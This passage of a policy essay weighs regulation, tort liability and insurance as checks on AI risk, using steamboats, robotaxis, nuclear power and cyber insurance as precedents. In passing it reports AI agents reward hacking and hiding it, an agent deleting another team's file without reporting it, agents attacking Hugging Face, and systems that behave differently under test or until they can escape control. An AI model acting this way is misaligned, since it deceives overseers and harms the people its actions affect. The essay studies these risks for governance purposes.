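So a race can return in an industry with strict rules if the company being inspected controls what the inspector knows. The FAA had delegated the work because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. Aviation did correct itself, but only after two crashes killed 346 people. Like Boeing, AI developers know their products better than any government does. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would help give them access, but he would also need to settle who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether the company must tell them when it changes a model after their review.

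### Did safety make Waymo successful?

Market discipline might partly deter companies from cutting safety, even without inspectors. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars and find that the safer ones were more successful commercially. They think safety was one cause of that success.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is their example of a careful company. By February 2026 it provided more than 400,000 rides a week, and investors valued it at $126 billion. A study led by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

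Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, collapsed after one accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because the company had not been open with them about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

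One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. Investigators criticised the company's safety culture, and Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in 2020, along with a $400 million investment. Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars in some cities.

Tesla fits the pattern least well. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, and that October federal regulators opened an investigation into traffic violations by its cars. But Tesla remained the world's most valuable carmaker. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, and in January 2026 it began running some cars without one.

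The Cruise case is good evidence that licensing works but weaker evidence for market discipline, because the state took Cruise's cars off the road before passengers had the chance to leave. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role in the industry as small but helpful, which seems too modest when the loss of a permit decided the contest between the industry's two leaders. Uber's exit could also be explained by its finances, since the unit was losing a great deal of money and the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides.

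Google's money may also explain both Waymo's caution and its success. Google started the project in 2009 and could afford to wait, whereas a poorer company might have had to launch early or close. With only four companies to compare, and conflicting evidence from Tesla, nobody can separate these explanations with much confidence.

### Why social media went differently

Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample to their own argument: social media, where harm is hard to trace to a particular feed. They add that transport has had more than a century to develop standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

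Even good experiments leave the attribution problem largely unsolved. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in 2018 and found that their wellbeing rose slightly. A parent can't use that average to determine whether an app caused one teenager's depression, and it doesn't show what would happen if a whole school logged off together. Governments can still act under such uncertainty, but their rules tend to be blunt. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms in December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook's launch.

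### Can AI buyers see safety?

Economists use the term "market for lemons", from American slang for a bad used car, for a market in which buyers can't judge quality. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that created a small one. Over ten rounds, participants could hand decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of several AI systems, some of which were poor. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad, and they learned little from experience. Showing them each system's accuracy helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But people who saw full information still handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

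Real buyers face a harder task because some AI agents cheat by reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI graders can both miss the cheating.

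In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan gave buyers better information. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

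Buyers can't rely on brand alone, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The ranking also depends on the danger being tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The estimates are rough, too. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a milder version of the problem with the $5 boiler inspection.

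Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It is too early to know whether it will, since the tracker opened only on 1 December. To show that sales follow safety scores, someone would have to compare spending on models of similar price and ability before and after the scores came out.

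The evidence from before the tracker is thin and not very encouraging. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A month later, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, suggesting that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic among American companies. Buyers did not obviously punish OpenAI, but this doesn't prove they were indifferent, because contracts take time to change.

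Consumers don't choose an AI assistant on trust alone. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%. The trust rankings measure reputation and experience rather than tested safety.

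Buyers may be better at avoiding products whose faults they can notice in use. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who talked to a more flattering chatbot than usual were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. That gives companies a reason to reduce flattery, but the effect is far too small to make them do it.

### The conditions of success

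Several features of steamboats and airliners helped regulation work, most obviously that their accidents were visible and easy to attribute. When a boiler exploded, people could tell when and where it happened and who owned it. Some AI failures are similar. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents, including 622 in which users attributed destructive actions to them. Only 217 reports concerned reward hacking. Cheating may be less common, but users also don't report cheating they haven't noticed.

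Accidents were also frequent, and each was small enough for society to survive and study. In the 14 years after Congress passed its first steamboat law, further explosions showed that the law didn't work. AI regulators can't count on having such a long series of survivable failures to learn from.

The regulator also needs authority over every competitor. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826. By then, according to one estimate, 41% of all steamboats ever built had sunk or been destroyed. Five other states followed over the next decade. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within its own state. Congress could regulate boats that crossed state lines, but it has no such power over an AI company in another country.

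Finally, the technology stayed much the same. The western steamboat engine had reached its basic form by the end of the 1830s, so the inspectors of 1852 knew what they would be looking at. Gray Swan, by contrast, lists three Gemini 4 models dated 10, 12 and 18 November 2026. A good test can still work after designs change. The water-pressure test worked on any boiler, whoever had built it, and AI regulators could look for tests that are just as general. But an AI agent that recognises a test may behave differently once the test is over, a problem steamboat inspectors didn't have because a boiler is as strong on the river as it is during an inspection.

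## Liability for harms larger than a company can pay

A court acts only after someone has been harmed, so it does not have to predict how an AI agent will behave after testing ends. The threat of damages still encourages companies to take care beforehand, and it leaves each one to decide which precautions are worth the money.

### How liability induces care

Suppose a factory machine has a 10% chance each year of an accident that does $1 million of damage to the neighbours, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A guard costing $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 2% and the expected harm to $20,000, so it is worth buying. A second guard, costing another $25,000 a year, would cut the chance to 1% but reduce the expected harm by only $10,000, so society is better off without it.

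Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. It therefore weighs the same costs and benefits as society does, and buys the first guard but not the second. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. If the court expects the first guard, the company will buy it, because $30,000 is much less than the $100,000 a year it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that both rules lead companies to take the right amount of care, as long as courts make no mistakes.

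But a careful company owes nothing under negligence for the $20,000 of expected harm that remains, so it will run more machines than it should. Courts usually judge how carefully a company did something, and seldom whether it should have done so much of it. Shavell mentions research and development as an activity that is hard to fit into a negligence standard. This is a problem for AI, where deciding to train a more capable model may be more dangerous than any lapse in testing it.

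The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, makes the same complaint about current American law. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, Weil expects that a developer that ran all the standard tests would escape liability if a criminal bypassed its safeguards, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak. He wants courts to treat developing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, for which companies are already strictly liable. The category covers uncommon activities that stay risky even when people are careful. Training a frontier model fits fairly well, since few companies do it, but using a chatbot is much too common to qualify.

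### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. In 2024 Anthropic used similar reasoning when it asked California's lawmakers to deter catastrophes instead of prescribing safety measures in advance, saying that best practice was still a research question. Weil agrees that regulators are badly placed to write detailed rules. But Anthropic wanted developers to be liable only if they had fallen short of best practice, and Weil replies that in such a young field, best practice may not be good enough. Opacity also reduces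 the developer's advantage, because a company that can't predict what its model will do may not know enough to choose the right precautions, even though it knows more than the government.

A company can easily escape a lawsuit when its victims don't know who harmed them, or that anyone did. If a hiring program wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant will probably never find out. In theory, courts can make up for missed cases by awarding larger damages in the cases they do hear, just as larger fines can make up for inspectors missing most offenders. That works only if courts know how many cases they miss and someone can sue at all. Weil doubts that anyone would have the right to sue over AI-generated election misinformation.

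Long supply chains can also let companies escape liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model whose weights anyone can download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court may be able to hold the local company responsible, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

Shavell (2005) estimates in *Liability for Accidents* that lawyers, courts and other expenses in liability cases consume a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives. These costs arise only when harm occurs, however, whereas a regulator must inspect safe and dangerous companies alike. This is a good argument for applying liability to the thousands of businesses that use AI, but it matters much less for frontier developers, because there are so few to inspect.

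*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. People who work on AI disagree about which should come first. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that liability should come first because it makes developers bear the risks they create. For the largest risks, though, developers would bear only a small part.

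### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose an AI company has $50 billion in assets, and its work has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. The company could halve the risk with a precaution costing $200 million a year.

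| Per year | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $25 million |
| Benefit of the precaution | $500 million | $25 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $200 million | $200 million |

The precaution is worth its cost to society but not to the company, so the company doesn't take it. Under strict liability, the company would need more than $400 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. Under negligence, it would need more than $200 billion, because a company that takes enough care avoids liability entirely instead of halving it. Shavell notes more generally that when companies can't pay in full, negligence gives them somewhat more incentive to take care than strict liability does. Strict liability, the rule Weil prefers, therefore controls the decision to build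 dangerous systems better but is less effective at getting these companies to take precautions.

The sums in the example are plausible. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate.

Evidence also suggests that companies respond to limited liability as the theory predicts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites Judson Boomhower's research on what happened when Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or show other financial security. Before the change, small producers could avoid paying for their pollution by going bankrupt. Afterward, they polluted less and produced less, and larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. AI developers are much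 bigger than those producers, but they might also cause much greater harm.

Shavell points out that a tax on risk would avoid the problem, because a company that could not pay for a catastrophe may still be able to pay the expected cost of one each year. The company in the example could afford a tax of $1 billion a year, and it would spend $200 million to halve the tax. But the government would have to estimate the risk in advance, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

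### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more cunning system might have hidden the same tendency until it could do far more damage. Weil would therefore have the court add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the larger risk the developer took.

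In the example, ordinary liability leaves $950 million a year of expected harm unpaid. Suppose smaller, related incidents happen in 10% of years. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion per incident, which the company can afford, would then cost it an average of $950 million a year, making up the missing amount. If the $200 million precaution halves the number of these incidents as well as the risk of catastrophe, it now saves the company $500 million a year, so the company will take it.

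This assumes that the small incidents and the catastrophe have the same cause. If a cheap patch stopped the incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely, the company would save the whole $950 million and society would lose its warnings. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the damages to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would have to judge this for systems that even their developers can't fully explain.

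The court would also need to estimate the risk. If it thought the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1% instead of 0.1%, the award would rise from $9.5 billion to $95 billion. At 0.01%, the award would fall to $950 million. Expert estimates vary about as widely. Friedman cites a survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put it above 50%.

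American courts probably lack the authority to make such awards today. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the Hugging Face break-in, which resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, had cost its victims $10 million, an award of nine times that would be $90 million, about 1% of what the example requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and the damages Weil proposes are mostly for the risk to such people. Legislation would help, since judges compare punitive awards with the penalties lawmakers have set for similar conduct, but it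 might not overcome the constitutional objection.

Even with full legal authority, the plan fails if near misses are rare. The example assumes 100 of them for every catastrophe. With only ten per catastrophe, they would occur in 1% of years, and each would have to cost the company $95 billion, nearly twice what it has. Weil accepts this limit and says approval regulation might then be necessary as a backstop. The limit is serious because the AI systems he fears most would behave well until they could escape human control, so they are the least likely to cause near misses first. His proposal is more convincing for dangers that appear first in milder forms, such as agents that break into other people's computers.

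### Making competitors share the cost

Friedman proposes instead that if a frontier company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest. American states already do something similar for insurance, where surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that has failed. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

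He hopes that companies with such a stake in one another's mistakes would share safety tools, agree on common practices and demand audits. This would counter the race directly, because a rival's carelessness would cost them money instead of being a competitive threat.

Suppose the scheme covered five companies like the one in the example, with $250 billion between them. Halving one company's risk would save the group $125 million a year in expected damages, which is still less than the $200 million the precaution costs. The precaution would be worthwhile only if there were more than eight such companies. The scheme would do some good, because a $100 million precaution with the same effect would become worthwhile for the group, though no company would take it alone. But the group's $250 billion would cover only a quarter of a trillion-dollar harm.

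The company that takes the risk also faces no larger bill than before, because the extra cost falls on its rivals. The proposal therefore works only if those rivals can see what the company is doing and make it stop. But AI companies guard their research closely. Rivals that agreed to slow down could also be breaking competition law, so Friedman would allow an exemption. His formula for the shares is also weak because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size rather than its care, so a large company that took every precaution might pay more than a small reckless one.

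Some companies might also take more risk if they expected their rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make a company exhaust its own assets first. He worries, however, that this could destroy a developer on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and technology to someone less careful. The scheme also works only if courts hold companies liable.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

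The best-known cases so far concern much smaller harms, especially the deaths of individual users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Garcia and other families also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of these suits on undisclosed terms.

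Investors once valued Character.AI at over $1 billion, but Futurism reported that it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid was roughly an eighth of what a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay over a single crash. A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against the company, and people seeking damages are usually paid after secured lenders. A company can therefore become judgment-proof long before it causes a catastrophe. One remedy Shavell discusses is to hold a richer party liable if it had some control over the risk, which is roughly what the families tried to do with Google.

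OpenAI faces many more suits, and by 1 December 2026 San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 of them together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for products. The families reply that the company designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional intimacy at the expense of safety, and that this is a product defect. The question was still in dispute at the start of December.

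Companies can also contest causation. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in its request for dismissal, said it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

State governments can sue even when individual victims don't. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The suits also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, liability would extend to conduct during development.

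The companies have changed some of their practices since the lawsuits began. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Fear of damages may have contributed to these changes, but so may bad publicity and the threat of new laws. The timing alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

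### European product liability

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove that an AI company was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

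The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive survived and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Software counts as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, so European courts won't have to settle the question OpenAI has raised in San Francisco. If a system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect or its effects, a court can presume them once the victim shows they are likely. Tran sees such reforms as a response to the disadvantage people face in proving how an AI system harmed them.

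The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. Businesses can't claim under it, and neither can people whose losses are purely financial. Developers can generally still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception may be generous for systems that nobody fully understands.

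The previous directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, provided the cap was at least €70 million. The new one removes that option, but it doesn't require developers to hold enough assets or insurance to pay a large claim. The company with $50 billion would still save money by skipping the $200 million precaution.

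## Insurance as a private regulator of AI risk

Requiring AI developers to insure against the harm they cause is one way to make them pay for more of it. The insurer's money would be available to victims, and the insurer would have its own reason to supervise the developer.

### How insurers reduce risk

The factory machine in the liability example has a 10% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage, and a $30,000 guard would cut that chance to 2%. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay for any accident and charges every factory $100,000 a year, the expected damage from an unguarded machine. The owner has no financial reason to buy the guard, because it would not lower the premium. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm.

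The insurer can fix this by charging only $20,000 to factories that have a guard, so that the owner saves $80,000 by spending $30,000. It could also make the guard a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the owner had removed it. Either way, the insurer has to know whether the guard is there, which is why insurers inspect factories. A deductible, under which the owner pays the first part of any loss, needs no inspection. But the guard is worth buying only if the deductible is above $375,000, which means the owner bears more than a third of the loss.

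Insurers also pay for safety measures that no single customer would. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street has reason to. Insurers can fund research into how losses happen for the same reason.

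Studies of car insurance suggest that it can make driving either riskier or safer. Trout cites work by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. He also cites a more recent American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Those drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so monitoring might have less effect on reckless drivers.

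### When a risk is insurable

A risk is insurable if private companies can cover it at a price customers will pay and still survive the claims. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine tests of insurability, including whether losses are random, how large the worst one could be, how often they occur, and whether the customer knows much more about the danger than the insurer.

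In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied these tests to generative AI. Generative AI failed three outright, including those for maximum possible loss and unequal information, and passed only one, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

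An insurer's worst loss depends heavily on whether its customers have accidents separately or together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the accidents are independent, it will get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so $20 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

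Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that the model fails for everyone at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs $1 billion to be sure it can pay every claim. These are correlated losses, and adding more customers who use the same model makes them larger.

### Electrical fires and car crashes

Electric lighting was a new fire hazard in the 1890s. Insurers sent William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. The following year, with money from fire insurers, he set up the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical products and listed the ones that passed, so insurers could check whether a building used listed equipment instead of testing every switch themselves.

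Underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its model codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them, but CSIS notes that almost all do, because insurers grade communities on how strictly they enforce the codes. It is hard to tell how many fires this prevented, since building materials, fire brigades and eventually smoke alarms also improved.

The data on cars are better. Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Trout and colleagues say its crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but they don't estimate how much.

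The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can't have caused most of the fall in the US road death rate. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the rate dropped from 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997. By 1959 it was already about 5.2, so nearly four fifths of the decline came before the Institute existed. The Institute began publishing its own crash-test ratings in 1995, some 16 years after the federal government started its programme.

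Insurers have a stronger claim to some credit for airbags. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule that would have required automatic seat belts or airbags. The insurer State Farm sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government in 1983. Charles Kahane of the federal road safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,500 lives between 1960 and 2012. Frontal airbags accounted for about 42,900 of them, or 7%, and seat belts for more than half. Insurers therefore helped save many thousands of people, but so did federal standards, seat-belt laws, better roads and better medicine.

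### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for frontier AI, because it has few operators and an accident could cost more than any of them could pay. In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made reactor owners responsible for all damage to the public but limited how much they would pay. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

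The money comes in layers. These are the limits for one accident at a large reactor, from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
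| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money | No set amount |

The first layer is conventional insurance sold by American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. No accident has required payments from the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million.

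Above the cap, the Act commits Congress only to consider further compensation and doesn't specify where the money would come from. The public therefore bears the remaining risk, either as taxpayers or as victims who go unpaid. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call this arrangement an unjustified subsidy, while supporters reply that it guarantees victims quick payment from an assured source.

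The second layer resembles Friedman's plan for AI companies to share the cost of a catastrophe, but the amount owed is the same for every reactor, however safe it is. The incentive for individual care comes from the first layer, where inspectors from American Nuclear Insurers can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that these surcharges match the government's safety findings reasonably well.

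Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is evidence that insurers can price a rare risk with very little data.

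The nuclear record is weaker evidence that insurers can regulate by themselves. Serious incidents at American plants have become more than ten times rarer, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and stations its own inspectors at the plants. Insurers supplemented this approval regulation, and nobody has tested what they would have achieved without it. They have also been cautious about how much they cover, and after inflation the nuclear pool offers no more cover than it did in 1957.

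### Why cyber insurance did little for security

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward companies for using them. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity at Tufts University, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that insurers never did this.

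Their central complaint is that most insurers based premiums mainly on a company's revenue and industry. Insurers did this because they relied on long questionnaires, which could establish that a company encrypted its data but not that it did so properly. A company that improved its security therefore paid the same as before, like the factory owner whose premium stayed at $100,000 with or without a guard. Insurers also faced a small race to the bottom, because one that demanded a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor.

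Cyber insurers also lacked data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Their own claims records were also incomplete. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, because victims might use the report in court. This advice reduces a company's liability but makes the next attack harder to prevent.

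Others think this verdict is too harsh. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard in the 2010s. New York's financial regulator was also requiring it by then, so how much insurers contributed is uncertain. Trout adds that some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of sending an annual questionnaire.

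American cyber insurers made money in 2017, paying out only 32.4% of their premiums even though the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses that year. Trout takes this as a sign that they price cyber risk well overall, and blames the later surge in claims largely on the pandemic. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation if the surge began in 2019. Even an insurer that stays profitable by charging the right average price can give no individual customer a reason to improve its security, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

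### The conditions for doing better

In an article that the Institute for Law and AI republished, Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff. He accepts much of their account of cyber insurance but argues that insurers can reduce AI risk if governments arrange the market properly. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which Dattani and Kvist co-founded, although he did the underlying research before joining.

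Insurance depends on liability, because a company has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to California's policy advisers. Trout wants developers to be liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, because insurers would then gain less by hiring lawyers and more by preventing accidents. His example is workers' compensation, which from the 1910s made American employers pay for injuries at work. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery was part of the reason.

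Insurers would also need to share records of AI failures and test systems repeatedly instead of relying on a form. Trout thinks the shortage of data is less serious than it was for nuclear power, because testers can cheaply attack an AI system, which nobody could do to a reactor. This is a fair point about ordinary faults, but it is weaker for agents that behave differently when they recognise a test.

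Even crude premiums could do some good if they rise with the scale of deployment, because a developer would then pay more to deploy a risky system more widely. Negligence law doesn't impose this cost on careful companies.

Trout would prefer to insure catastrophes through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. AI developers would use it to insure one another, fund safety research together and inspect each other's practices. If they refused to form one, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and make insurers offer it through a joint company. Trout would not let a developer meet this requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, because a captive isn't independent enough to challenge its parent. A mutual with a handful of members could have a milder form of this problem, since its largest customers would also be its owners.

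Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, favours compulsory insurance over letting developers choose their own safety auditors. An auditor who approves a dangerous model might lose some reputation, whereas an insurer would lose its own capital. But competition among cyber insurers suggests that having money at stake isn't enough when customers can choose the insurer with the easiest inspection. Trout's single specialised insurer would deal with that problem better than an open market.

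### The AI insurance market in 2026

Many companies already have some protection through policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, known as "silent" cover. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies in January 2026. More than 60 insurers have since applied to use AI exclusions, and in April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. CSIS describes the result as regulation by withdrawal, because insurers are refusing to cover AI instead of setting conditions for covering it.

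The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover just because someone accused it of using AI. But insurers with permission to exclude AI claims won't necessarily do so. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no plans to use it.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect specialist AI policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about the market, though cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Its commercial success also doesn't contradict Schwarcz and Wolff's view that it did little for security.

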